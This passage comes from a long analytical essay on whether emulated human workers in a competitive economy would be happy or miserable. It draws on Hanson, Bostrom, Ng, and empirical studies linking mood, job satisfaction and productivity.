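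The constant also matters when the worker can influence how long a job lasts. Imagine one of Hanson's spurs, which stops when its task is done. It finds each hour of work slightly unpleasant, at −1, and gets 10 points of satisfaction from finishing. Ignoring discounting, a five-hour method is worth 5 and an eight-hour method is worth 2, so the spur chooses the faster method. If a tweak makes every hour 2 points more pleasant, the five-hour method is worth 15 and the eight-hour method 18, so the spur chooses the slower one. Making every hour 2 points less pleasant would not change its original choice. The spur's employer would therefore have a reason to make its work somewhat unpleasant, or to reward speed in some other way.

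Dissatisfied agents can learn faster because subtracting a constant from every reward, though it does not change which choice is best, can change how quickly an agent finds it. The agents in the grid started with a value of zero for every square, so subtracting 0.95 from each reward made the squares they had tried look worse than the ones they had not. Optimistic starting values can have the same effect. If an agent received the full reward but started with a value of 95 for every square, each visit to an empty square would disappoint it by the same amount, and its choices would be identical to those of the dissatisfied agent throughout. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison could not be reduced to optimistic starting values in their simulations, but the two are equivalent for a fixed aspiration level in an endless task, provided the starting values are high enough. An employer who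 needed restless workers could therefore make them hopeful about untried options instead of discontented.

### Glad workers and glum ones

Mood affects energy, attention and willingness to take risks, so some moods may be more productive than others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if the owners of emulated workers can set the workers' moods and want the highest return, how happy the workers are will depend on which moods are most productive in their jobs.

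Bostrom thinks the fact that most people are at least moderately happy is only weak evidence that moderate happiness would remain useful to a human mind. The moods that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help a modified emulation in a virtual office. He suggests, for example, that cheerfulness may have evolved as a form of advertising, because a cheerful person seems healthy, well liked and confident of the future, and is therefore more popular. If so, people may be more cheerful than their work requires, and the extra cheerfulness would last only as long as it kept impressing others.

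In an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives reasons to doubt that such advertising would last. He observes that many showy displays in nature exist to attract mates, whereas emulations would reproduce by copying. Emulations might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. An employer with access to an emulation's records would not need to see it smile to know that it was doing well.

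The paper describes a future that Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy humour, games, art, friendship and conversation for their own sake because those tastes were useful to their ancestors. In a sufficiently competitive future, the fittest minds might lack these tastes and spend all their time on repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". These workers could still be conscious, but even without pain they would have lost most of what makes human life worthwhile.

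*Superintelligence* raises a worse possibility, that a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes may be the most productive attitude in most jobs. Joyful people may be more given to creative leaps, which most employers might not want. Bostrom pictures a worker gasping for breath on a steep treadmill, whose next break, 49 years away, will also be its death. He presents this as a possibility that nobody knows to be false, not as a prediction. He also considers the opposite case, in which joyful eagerness turns out to be the most productive state and the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

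Bostrom's argument shows that we lack evidence about work, but it does not show that the work would be grim. The claim about anxious workers is plausible for proofreading but much less plausible for sales or research. Hanson also expects machines to do the dullest jobs.

In the long run, Bostrom adds, pleasure and pain might both disappear. An advanced artificial mind could compare outcomes on an explicit scale without feeling anything about them. Workers with such minds would be neither unhappy nor contented. But as long as the workers are close copies of human beings, their owners have to motivate them with the feelings human brains already have.

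### Whether a crowded population must be frustrated

In a blog post, *True Em Grit*, Hanson considered the idea that ems should feel "hunger, pain, desire, and deep frustration" because such feelings are useful. This is hard to reconcile with the happy workaholics in his book unless the useful pains are brief or mild.

One reader extended the idea in the comments, arguing that under strong enough selection, ems will come to want whatever leads to more copies of themselves. The population will grow until it has used up the available resources. After that, most attempts to make more copies must fail, so most ems will spend their lives not getting what they want.

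A second commenter replied that if farmers raise pigs until one more pig costs as much as it sells for, the world will hold as many pigs as farmers can profitably raise, yet every one of them might be content. The first commenter answered that breeders do not select pigs for making choices that increase the number of pigs, but ems do make choices that increase their own numbers, so selection would shape what they want.

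The answer depends partly on who decides how many copies to make. If owners decide, ems are in much the same position as the pigs, and a strong desire to be copied would not increase their numbers. If ems decide for themselves, the first commenter is probably right that those who want copies will multiply. But they would not necessarily be frustrated, because a full population determines how often ems get copied, not how they feel about an average result. In Rayo and Becker's model, the threshold for happiness would move to what an em could reasonably expect, so ems that seldom made copies would stop being disappointed about it. Selection might equally produce ems that were pleased with an average number of copies and delighted with more, and they would try just as hard as ems that were miserable with the average and merely relieved by more.

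### Is pain the stronger spur?

If raising all of an animal's feelings by the same amount would not change its behaviour, it is puzzling that animals suffer at all. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng raised this puzzle in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). An animal would still look for food if starving were merely less enjoyable than eating. Ng's explanation was that strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, use up energy and tissue, and each additional unit of feeling uses up more than the one before. Evolution can therefore use fewer of an animal's resources by motivating it with some enjoyment for success and some suffering for failure, rather than with a great deal of enjoyment alone.

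Suppose an animal fails three times out of four, and success has to feel 4 units better than failure to keep it trying. If the resources a feeling uses are proportional to the square of its strength, the most efficient combination is 3 units of enjoyment for each success and 1 unit of suffering for each failure. Total enjoyment then equals total suffering, because failure is three times as common. If resource use rises with the cube of the strength, the most efficient combination is about 2.5 units of enjoyment and 1.5 of suffering, and total suffering is greater. If it rises more slowly, with the strength to the power 1.5, the most efficient combination is 3.6 units of enjoyment and 0.4 of suffering, and total enjoyment is greater.

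Ng originally concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, because so many animals die before they can reproduce. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in his model. The corrected model does not show which predominates.

The energy that emotions use matters to an animal, but this concern would nearly vanish for emulated workers, because a computer presumably needs about as much electricity to simulate a cheerful brain as a sad one. The remaining drawback would be distraction. Terror and ecstasy both make it hard to concentrate on work, so owners would have reason to avoid both extremes.

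Carl Shulman asked a related question in his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the essay introduced the word hedonium for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and dolorium for its counterpart in pain. Shulman's default assumption was that the best arrangement for pleasure produces as much pleasure per unit of energy as the best arrangement for pain produces pain. He thought evolution made humans feel the worst pains more strongly than the greatest pleasures because an animal loses all its future offspring when it dies but gains at most a few from a single act of sex. Minds with a different history need not have the same bias.

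Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which is meaningless without a defined unit of each. He adds that equal efficiency would not imply equal intensity, since the worst pain might still be far more intense than the greatest pleasure. These objections seem right, but employers would only need to know which feelings make workers more productive, and they could learn that by measuring the work.

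Magnus Vinding doubts that the bias against pleasure would disappear. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, he argues that very intense suffering has evidently helped animals compete, which is some evidence that it would help future minds compete too. He also questions whether people pursue pleasure at all. They may instead be driven by unpleasant cravings, and the best they can reach is relief when a craving is satisfied. If so, an owner who wanted a more driven worker would have to strengthen its cravings.

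The evolutionary argument looks weaker for emulations than Vinding allows. An animal that dies loses everything in a moment, but an em with a saved copy from that morning loses only a day's memories. An em can also gain far more than an animal, because an employer might choose to make a million copies of it. Vinding considers a similar point about humans, that the most powerful men had enormous numbers of children, and replies that this took continual effort whereas death takes only a moment. But being chosen for mass copying would also take an em only a moment. If the strength of feelings depends on the size of possible losses and gains, ems should feel less dread and more hope than animals do.

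However, employers care about the stakes of the job. A missed deadline can cost a law firm more than a brilliant day's work would earn, so Ines's fear of mistakes is useful to her employer. An inventor can fail for months and then recover all the losses with one success, so an employer would prefer one who is excited by success and not much bothered by failure. Selection for productivity might therefore produce anxious lawyers and hopeful inventors.

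### Replacing pain with degrees of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce proposes eliminating suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he describes feedback mechanisms in the nervous system that prevent nearly everyone from being very happy for long. Even in an ideal environment, he thinks, most people would sometimes be bored, depressed or anxious. He proposes using biotechnology to change these mechanisms so that people experience only varying degrees of well-being. Mistakes would not hurt, but people would still learn from them because success would feel better.

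The result about constants supports him, because raising every feeling by the same amount preserves all the differences between them. A bookkeeper whose moods ranged from 5 to 8 would have as much reason to get the accounts right as one whose moods ranged from −3 to 0. The usual complaint that happy people would have no reason to do anything is therefore based on confusing the level of happiness with its variation.

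Rayo and Becker's two limits suggest a better objection. Suppose a brain can feel anything from −10 to 10 and can't notice differences smaller than 1. It then has about twenty distinguishable steps for comparing its options. With only the pleasant half, it would have about ten and would confuse some good choices with slightly worse ones. Under competition, that could be enough for the older design, with its full range, to win. Relying on pain alone would have the same disadvantage, so this is an argument for using both. Owners could avoid the loss by moving the whole range upwards, but that may require more than the small tweaks Hanson thinks possible.

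Pleasure and pain may not be interchangeable in the brain either. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues from neuroscience that they are not symmetrical. A copy of a human brain would inherit any such difference. Brian Tomasik's essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* collects possible explanations for the mixture of feelings in animals, but he writes that he is still very confused about it. He also doubts that future minds would adopt Pearce's scheme out of kindness, even if it worked.

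### What owners would do with tweaks

How much kindness is needed, if any, depends on the scheme's cost. If a tweak to a worker's baseline mood has no effect on output, whoever controls the worker can choose the baseline without losing out to competitors. A worker who asked for a better mood could have it for the price of the tweak. A government could require it, and firms would gain nothing by breaking the law. But an owner who disliked a worker could also make it miserable for years without losing customers.

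But Bostrom argues that if pleasant moods reduce output even slightly, those who gave up output for enjoyment would lose ground to rivals who did not, and a single country could not resist this competition for long. He thinks only a worldwide authority could give minds that enjoy life enough reward to survive.

In some cases, owners would have a selfish reason to improve workers' moods. If workers can quit, raising a reluctant worker's baseline mood could be cheaper than raising its pay. Bostrom suggests giving emulations a way out, into death if necessary, in case their lives become not worth living. This would protect the workers who used it and make misery expensive for owners, who would have to replace them. Owners who could prevent workers from leaving would lose this reason and might add punishment, as employers of forced labour have done.

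Tweaks would also let owners adjust feelings separately, whereas evolution could only select among whole brains. An owner could lower a worker's aspirations after training, when there was less left to discover. In one of Dubey and colleagues' grids, agents similarly did better if their aspiration level fell by a tenth halfway through life. Another owner might find that a little anxiety is profitable on the last evening of the tax year, and add it only then. Owners seeking profit would favour both changes, although the first makes the worker happier and the second less happy.

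Hanson says that ems could learn how good they are at their jobs from the records of their many copies, and that some would be unhappy with what they found. He remarks that they might avoid the information if their unhappiness reduced output enough. Suppose that knowing its true performance helps a worker choose suitable tasks and raises its output by 5%. If disappointment lowered output by 8%, the loss would outweigh that gain, so the worker would be left uninformed and stay cheerful. If the loss were only 3%, the worker would get the information and be unhappy.

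## Experiments on mood and output

When cheerful workers get more done, their mood may be the cause or the result. To find out which, researchers have to change people's moods in some way unrelated to the work and then measure their output. Few have managed this. *Happiness and productivity* (2025), a research synthesis, concludes that a causal effect probably exists but that the evidence for it is "thin on the ground".

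### Comedy clips and paid arithmetic

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, paid students at an elite university for the sums they added up correctly. Before the task, they randomly assigned students to watch either a comedy clip or a neutral one. In another version, they cheered people up with fruit, chocolate and bottled drinks. Across three types of experiment, the people they had made happier were about 12% more productive.

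A fourth study looked at people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family. They were less happy and got less done. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not assign misfortunes at random, and grief can deprive a person of sleep and time as well as happiness.

Oswald and colleagues suggest that happier people spend less time worrying about what is wrong in their lives and so have more attention for the sums. These worries are unrelated to the task, unlike Ines's fear of missing something in the file.

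Iwasaki, in *Happiness Makes Workers More Productive*, repeated the experiment online with 6,201 Japanese employees and civil servants. Participants watched a minute of either comedy or moving shapes, then did additions for three minutes, with a small bonus for the top 800. Excluding careless respondents and those who could not say what the clip had shown left 3,932 people. The comedy did not raise mood in this sample as a whole or in any of ten regions, so Iwasaki tested the 47 prefectures and found that it raised mood only in Tokyo, where the people who had picked the clip worked. Among the 494 participants there, those who saw the comedy got 9 to 12% more sums right.

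That is close to the original 12%, but it adds little support. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 47 tests should give two or three false alarms, and about half of those would point towards a better mood. In Tokyo, the comedy group may have included more cheerful people by chance. If cheerful people are quicker at sums for some other reason, that group would have done better whatever it watched.

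Iwasaki also found that people whose spouse was seriously ill or had died within the past year solved 11 to 17% fewer sums than other married people. Only five participants had lost a spouse, so nearly all of this difference comes from people with a sick husband or wife, many of whom were presumably tired from looking after them.

### Selling phone contracts in bad weather

Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed 1,157 sales staff doing their ordinary jobs at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months. An email every Thursday asked the staff how happy they had felt that week, and they answered by clicking one of five faces, which the researchers converted into a scale from 0 to 10. The average was about 4, and the most common answer was the unhappiest face. Company records showed how much each person sold, typically about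 25 sales a week.

A good week for sales might put people in a good mood, so the researchers needed something that changed mood without depending on sales. They used gloomy weather, measured by the number of days with fog, rain or snow near each call centre. The buildings ranged from warehouses with almost no windows to glass towers. Gloomy weather made staff less happy in the buildings with many windows but had no clear effect in those with few, and sales followed the same pattern. Customers rang from all over the country, and the system did not route them by location, so the weather at a call centre should have been unrelated to which customers it served.

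This method, which economists call instrumental variables, divides the effect of gloom on sales by its effect on happiness. When visible gloom rose by one standard deviation, happiness fell by about 0.2 points and sales fell by about 2.6%. If gloom affects sales only through mood, a one-point rise in happiness increases sales by about five times as much, or 13%. The estimate is 3.36 more sales per week, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 5.99, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

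The estimate assumes that gloom affects sales only through mood, and the division also multiplies any error in that assumption by five. If dark skies made people sleepy and this alone lowered sales by 1%, the estimate for a point of happiness would be about 5 percentage points too high. Bellet and colleagues found no sign that temperature, sick leave or customer demand explained their result, but they concede that daylight might affect workers' sleep and that rain might be noisier against glass.

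When the analysis leaves out the weather, the connection is much weaker, with workers selling only about 1.4% more in weeks when they reported being one point happier. Bellet and colleagues think this figure is far too low. Measurement error probably explains part of the gap, since five cartoon faces are a crude measure of a week's mood. But a tenfold gap could also arise if the weather lowered sales in some way other than through mood, so the evidence that the effect is positive is stronger than the evidence for its size.

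The extra sales came mostly from turning more calls into purchases. Happier staff also answered slightly more calls, 5.3 an hour instead of 5, but they did not take fewer breaks or work longer. Happiness had almost no effect on routine order-taking. It helped most when staff were persuading existing customers to renew or upgrade a contract, especially in weeks when customers across the country were dissatisfied. A good mood seems to have made staff better at dealing with people, which would matter much more for an emulated salesman than for an emulated bookkeeper.

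### When better moods meant fewer calls

*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same method and got the opposite result. The study covered 2,720 workers at an American retailer's nine call centres, most of whom answered questions and dealt with complaints and returns. When workers logged in to a staff website, they were asked whether they felt frustrated, exhausted, so-so, good or unstoppable, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The study used variation in mood caused by rain that day and by whether a local sports team had won or lost the day before.

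Using both sources together, Coviello and colleagues estimate that a one-step improvement in mood lowered calls per hour by 1.07, or 15% of the average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 27%. Workers spent more time off the phone and unavailable, about 13.5% of their hours instead of 9.4%, but their calls did not get longer. For rain alone, the paper's text gives the drop as 9% of the average, but the figures in its results table work out to 19%.

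These large percentages come from very small differences in what people actually did:

| | British Telecom | American retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Gloomy weather changed mood by | −0.20 on a scale from 0 to 10 | −0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Gloomy weather changed output by | −2.6% (sales) | +0.7% (calls per hour) |
| Implied effect of a mood one unit better | +13% | −19% |

Because rain changed the Americans' mood so little, the division multiplies any other effect of rain on calls about 27 times. Coviello and colleagues checked for several, including traffic, customer demand and time lost to rearranging plans, and found nothing. But people may also take fewer breaks outside on wet days. If that added even one call every fifty hours, it would account for about 0.5 of the 1.3 calls in the estimate for rain. The sports results are reassuring because they are similar and don't depend on the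 weather. But people may also spend time discussing a win, which could reduce their calls even if their mood hasn't improved.

### What might reconcile the two results

The two studies may partly have measured different things, because selling differs from processing calls. At British Telecom, answering more calls did not lead to more sales, and a worker who charmed customers could do well while working slowly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also counted calls per hour, and a better mood raised that number in Britain and lowered it in America.

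Coviello and colleagues place more emphasis on how workers are paid. A better mood lowered output among workers who earned at most 20% of their pay from results, made no clear difference to those who earned between 20% and 60% that way, and seemed to help the few who earned more than 80%. They warn that this comparison is imperfect because people who perform well earn more results-based pay. Comparing job types avoids that problem but gives weaker support for the role of pay. Sales staff earned about 30% of their pay from results and customer service staff almost none, yet when mood improved by one step, calls per hour fell by about 0.8 in both groups. The only clear difference was in time off the phone, which rose by 2 percentage points among sales staff and 2.8 among customer service staff.

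Another possible explanation is how much freedom the workers had. The American workers could pause the system whenever they wanted a break, and they seem to have done so more often when they felt good. British Telecom's staff followed a schedule on their screens and had little say in how much they worked once they had sat down. Good moods may therefore make people both better at their work and more willing to stop, with the net effect on output depending on how easily they can stop. In another call-centre study, reported by CBS News, workers in a bad mood took more breaks and answered fewer calls, which does not fit this pattern. However, that study recorded moods without changing them.

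If freedom to stop is the explanation, emulated workers would be more like British Telecom's staff. Owners could log every second of the workers' time, pay them by results or allow fewer breaks. Workers in a good mood would then have little opportunity to produce less, and any benefit of the mood to the quality of their work would remain. This would help Hanson's good-mood premise, but the workers would be less free to stop, which people in a good mood like to do.

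### When a low mood may help

Coviello and colleagues suspect that fear explains part of their result. They cite experiments in which people in a bad mood overestimated the frequency of risks unrelated to whatever had upset them. A call-centre worker on fixed pay has little to gain from working harder, but can be fired for slacking. In a bad mood, the worker thinks dismissal is more likely and so keeps taking calls. In line with this, a better mood reduced calls only among people with less than about 13 months in the job, who presumably had the most reason to fear losing it.

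The same explanation implies that a bad mood reduces the output of people who are paid by results. They may expect to fail however hard they try, and so give up. The effect of an em's mood on its output would then depend on whether its owner relied on threats or rewards. An em that expects to be switched off if it loses its job has much more to fear than a call-centre worker, so a gloomy mood might make it work harder still.

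Low moods might also help with work that requires caution or concentration. Coviello and colleagues cite experiments in which good moods made people more willing to take risks and easier to distract. These findings support Bostrom's suggestion that anxious workers may be more productive in some jobs.

But cautious people aren't always accurate, and someone who sees errors everywhere will waste hours on files that were correct the first time. Bellet and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that good moods can help, including an experiment in which physicians in a good mood were less inclined to cling to their first idea about a case. *The effects of happiness and hope on executive functions* (2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 19 effect sizes, which suggests that positive emotions make no difference to basic mental control, such as holding information in mind or switching between tasks.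 So there is some evidence that gloom makes people careful, but little that it makes them better at careful work.

### A good morning or a good life

All these experiments tested small, short-lived changes in mood. The students were happier for part of an afternoon, and the sales staff for a week at most. The participants were also free people who went home to their families and could leave their jobs. None of them worked 12-hour days indefinitely at subsistence pay, and nobody could adjust their moods directly.

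A temporary lift in mood could raise output because the mood is good or because it is better than usual. If the lift helps only because the mood is better than usual, a permanent lift would stop working once the worker got used to it. Bellet and colleagues found that mood affected sales about equally in people who were generally happy and people who were generally unhappy. This finding is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether a cheerful temperament would raise output as much as a temporary good mood does.

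Changes in working conditions last longer, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of mood. Bellet and colleagues mention an experiment in which a Chinese call centre let staff work from home. Positive emotions rose by 0.55 standard deviations and productivity by 13%, about what the British Telecom estimate would predict. But people at home may also have had fewer interruptions, so happiness may not have caused the gain. Coviello and colleagues also note that a firm that kept its workers gloomy would lose them to other employers, which their short-term study could not detect.

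A short-lived effect might be enough for Hanson's spurs, which work on only one task. An employer could save a copy of Ines on a morning when she was rested and in a good mood, and start every spur from that copy. Each spur would then benefit from the mood while it lasted, perhaps for the spur's whole existence. The employer would have no reason to care whether Ines was generally cheerful or how she felt for the rest of the week.

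This makes the experiments more relevant to spurs than to ems with long careers. It also weakens the link between the good-mood premise and the temperament premise, because an employer would need each original to be in a good mood only once, and even gloomy people are sometimes in a good mood. However, the arithmetic experiments measured only minutes of work, so they do not show whether the mood or its benefit would last through a 12-hour day.

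### What a 10% gain would be worth

Even a modest effect of mood on output could determine which workers exist. Suppose an employer can choose between two copies of the bookkeeper who costs $240 a day to run, and the copies differ only in mood. At current prices, the ordinary copy does $245 worth of bookkeeping a day, for a profit of $5. The cheerful copy does 10% more, worth $269.50, for a profit of $29.50, nearly six times as much.

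Other employers would switch to cheerful copies too, and the price of bookkeeping would fall until a cheerful copy barely covered its costs. An ordinary copy would then earn about $218 a day and lose its employer $22. A human worker who is 10% less productive can accept lower pay, but an emulated worker's pay can hardly fall if it is already at subsistence. Without a subsidy, ordinary copies would disappear from the profession.

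On the British Telecom estimate, raising output by 10% takes an increase in happiness of about three-quarters of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. At the low end of the confidence interval, the same increase would raise output by only about 2%. Once prices had adjusted, even that 2% gain in happier copies would cost the employer of an ordinary copy nearly $5 a day. With margins this thin, a small gain would eventually determine which copies employers used.

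Employers could also measure the effect far more precisely than any researcher has. Suppose a copy's output varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. If an employer tweaked the mood of 200 copies and left another 200 alone, the difference in average output between the groups would have a standard error of 3%, so a gain of 10% would probably be clear after a single day. With 20,000 copies in each group, the standard error would be 0.3%, and even a gain of 1% would be detectable.

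Such a trial could easily produce different results for different jobs. Emulated sales staff might sell more when cheerful, as British Telecom's staff apparently did. Bookkeeping may be more like routine order-taking, where happiness made almost no difference. If so, the employer would gain little by choosing one copy over the other.

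## Surveys of ordinary, exceptional and compulsive workers

Surveys directly compare people with one another, as an employer choosing whom to scan would. The experiments on mood mostly tested how the same kind of worker performs in a better or worse mood, so they provide little evidence about whether the best workers are cheerful by temperament.

### Satisfied workers and good workers

Across 312 samples totaling 54,471 workers, the average correlation between job satisfaction and job performance is 0.18. Correcting for measurement error raises it to 0.30, the same value as in the main worked example of selection.

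The correction matters because studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate only moderately, at about 0.52. This noise lowers the observed correlation between satisfaction and performance. Statisticians correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability. Dividing 0.18 by √0.52 gives 0.25, and a similar correction for noise in the satisfaction questionnaires raises it to about 0.30. Riketta (2008), in *The Causal Relation Between Job Attitudes and Performance*, notes that several researchers think this correction can bias the result. A milder version, based on how consistently a single supervisor answers, gives 0.25 instead of 0.30.

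Even 0.30 is a weak correlation. If satisfaction and performance both follow bell curves, about 60 of every 100 workers in the more satisfied half are also in the better-performing half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. But few things predict performance much better. Conscientiousness, which employers often test for, correlates with performance at only 0.23.

Supervisors might simply give higher ratings to cheerful staff. That cannot be the main explanation, because the corrected correlation is still 0.26 when researchers use objective records such as sales. The strength of the connection does vary a great deal between studies, and some of the variation follows the type of job:

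| Occupation | Corrected correlation between job satisfaction and performance |
|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers | 0.45 |
| Managers and supervisors | 0.34 |
| Clerical workers | 0.34 |
| Teachers | 0.33 |
| Salespeople | 0.28 |
| Accountants | 0.26 |
| Labourers | 0.26 |
| Nurses | 0.19 |

Only the figure for nurses clearly differs from most of the others. The contrast is sharper when jobs are grouped by complexity, with a correlation of 0.52 in the most complex jobs and 0.29 in the rest. This favours Hanson, who expects machines to take the dullest work. However, the 0.52 figure comes from only 24 samples, whose results vary widely.

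These studies also compare colleagues who already hold similar jobs. Employers of emulations would choose from a much wider range of people, and nobody has measured the correlation across that range.

### Which comes first

Riketta combined 16 panel studies, which measured the same employees' attitudes and performance at least twice, on average nine months apart. In the 14 studies that covered satisfaction, workers' satisfaction in the first survey correlated at 0.14 with their performance in the second. Most of that correlation reflects a link already present in the first survey, where satisfaction and performance correlated at 0.17. Performance in the two surveys correlated at 0.63, so a correlation of 0.17 × 0.63, or 0.11, would have appeared even if satisfaction had no effect. Satisfaction could therefore account for only about 0.03 of the 0.14.

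The same calculation in the other direction shows no effect of performance on later satisfaction. In studies with a gap of 7 to 12 months, people who performed well became slightly less satisfied. Riketta suggests that some of them had given up hope of a fair reward.

This is some evidence against the idea that productive people are happy because of what success brings them. If rewards explained the correlation, good performance at one survey should have led to greater satisfaction at the next. But the employees had been in their organisations for four and a half years on average, so many may already have had their rewards, and a promotion can take longer than nine months. A study of this kind would also miss effects that fade within weeks. Attitudes predicted later performance better over gaps of up to six months, with a coefficient of 0.12, than over longer gaps.

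Surveys of what makes people like their jobs give another reason to doubt that pay is the main cause. Across 37 countries, relationships with colleagues and managers predict job satisfaction best, and pay comes third. In a European survey, wages rank ninth of 20 characteristics. An emulation on subsistence pay could still have pleasant colleagues, especially if employers copied whole teams that got on well.

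A stable trait that raises both satisfaction and performance would fit the panel results. Judge and Mount (2002) report that job satisfaction correlates with conscientiousness (0.26), extraversion (0.25), agreeableness (0.17) and neuroticism (−0.29). Hanson expects selection to favour the first three traits and low neuroticism, so the people he describes would tend to like their jobs. No single trait explains much, though. If conscientiousness raises both satisfaction and performance, it contributes only 0.26 × 0.23, or 0.06, to the 0.30 correlation between them.

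Job satisfaction is an opinion about a job, but *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect*, a 2005 review by Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener, examined something closer to temperament. It combined 225 papers, with more than 275,000 participants, and defined happy people mainly as those who are often in a good mood. Such people earned more and received better ratings from supervisors, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. In studies that followed people over time, happiness often came before success. The review is the best survey evidence for the temperament premise, because a scan would copy a tendency to be in a good mood. But early happiness can predict later success without causing it, if happy people were already doing better at the start.

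### Engaged workers

Engagement correlates more strongly with performance than satisfaction does. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.37 across 166 samples. The correlations for the three parts of engagement are similar, at 0.36 for both energy and dedication and 0.38 for absorption.

That figure probably overstates how closely engagement tracks performance, because it includes studies in which workers judged their own performance. According to *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, people's ratings of their own work correlate at only 0.22 with their supervisors' ratings. Someone who thinks well of everything will report being both engaged and good at the job. Engagement also overlaps with performance by definition, since energy and dedication are most of what a supervisor wants in a worker.

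Gallup, a polling company that sells engagement surveys to employers, reports a still higher correlation of 0.49 with a combined measure of performance, based on 736 studies. But Gallup compares whole units, such as offices and shops, and averaging over each unit removes many of the differences between individuals. A unit in a good location may also be both more profitable and more pleasant to work in. An employer therefore can't use the figure to decide which individual to copy.

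There is also some doubt about what Gallup measures. Briner (2015), in *What is employee engagement and does it matter?*, points out that Gallup's questionnaire correlates at 0.91 with an ordinary measure of job satisfaction across units. The two measures are therefore nearly the same, and engagement adds little to what satisfaction already shows.

Research on burnout may not supply the missing evidence about misery. *The link between burnout and job performance* (2023) reports that performance in corporate roles correlates at −0.41 with inefficacy, the part of burnout that consists of feeling ineffective at work. But people who perform badly may feel ineffective simply because they know they perform badly. Ines, the invented tax lawyer, is tense but would not count as burnt out on this measure.

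### How people feel while they work

Most workers around the world say they are satisfied with their jobs. Yet when researchers ask people how they feel at random moments, work ranks among the least pleasant things they do.

Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used a phone app called Mappiness to ask tens of thousands of British adults how happy they were and what they were doing, and collected more than a million answers in 2010 and 2011. They compared each person's answers during different activities, so the results don't depend on whether cheerful people work more. Of 40 activities, only being ill in bed made people less happy than paid work. The result held after they allowed for the time of day, the day of the week and whatever else the person was doing.

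The gap may arise because people judge their jobs by comparing themselves with the unemployed, or by what they have achieved, just as a marathon runner may feel dreadful at the twentieth mile and still be glad of the race for years. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, but the gap is a serious problem for Hanson's argument because work would fill much of an em's waking life and almost all of a spur's.

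The study shows that people feel worse at work than elsewhere, but they may still feel mildly good in both places. It also averages over all kinds of jobs and workers, so it does not show whether the most productive workers enjoy work more than their colleagues do.

Research on flow gives a more favorable picture of work. In *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave 78 workers pagers that went off at random times for a week. At each signal, the workers recorded how challenging their activity was and how much skill they were using. The researchers counted a moment as flow if both were above that person's own average. By this definition, people were in flow 54% of the time when working and 18% of the time when at leisure. Managers were in flow at work more often than clerical and blue-collar workers.

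People felt more active, creative and satisfied in flow than out of it. Even so, they were more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work than when they were at leisure. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggest that people ignore their own experience and rely on the common belief that work is an imposition. Alternatively, the definition of flow may fail to capture absorption. Work is usually more demanding than watching television, so it will often count as flow whether or not the worker is absorbed. Someone with a hard tax case and the skill to handle it meets both conditions even if they are waiting for the day to end.

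In 2021, David Harris and colleagues combined later studies of flow and performance and found an average correlation of 0.31. The studies came from sport and gaming, where playing well may produce flow as much as flow improves play. The figure may not hold for paid work, but if it does, selecting workers for output would also favour people who are easily absorbed.

Copying could help preserve flow. A human bookkeeper who repeats a task every day eventually finds it too easy, but each new spur starts with the skill and memories of the same saved copy, so the task would always be new to it. However, an employer would have no reason to keep the work challenging. If a more skilled spur made fewer errors at the same price, the employer would use that spur even if it found the work boring.

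Long hours are a separate problem. When Japan cut its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 and South Korea cut its own from 44 to 40, the life satisfaction of affected workers and their spouses rose. Hanson's ems would work longer hours instead. But part of the human gain presumably came from time with family, which a spur that lives for a single workday would hardly miss.

### The wealthy, the athletic and the gifted

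Hanson compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Psychologists have studied several groups like these, usually after their members had become successful.

For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), Ed Diener, Jeff Horwitz and Robert Emmons wrote to 100 of the richest Americans on the Forbes list. The 49 who answered said they were happy 77% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary people from the same areas. Unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. More importantly, the survey can't separate the effect of temperament from that of money, and an emulated copy would keep the person's temperament but not their wealth.

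In 2018, Grant Donnelly and colleagues reported surveys of more than 4,000 millionaires. The richest were only slightly happier than the rest, and people who had earned their fortunes were somewhat happier than those who had inherited them. The difference between earners and heirs can't come from wealth alone. It may reflect the earners' energetic and cheerful temperament, or their pride in having succeeded.

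Athletes provide a better test, because sport selects strictly for performance. Vincent Gouttebarge and colleagues combined studies of elite athletes in 2019 and estimated that 34% of those still competing had symptoms of anxiety or depression. The questionnaires in these studies pick up mild symptoms, which many people outside sport have too. When Paul Gorczynski and colleagues compared high-performance athletes with non-athletes in 2017, they found no clear difference in depressive symptoms.

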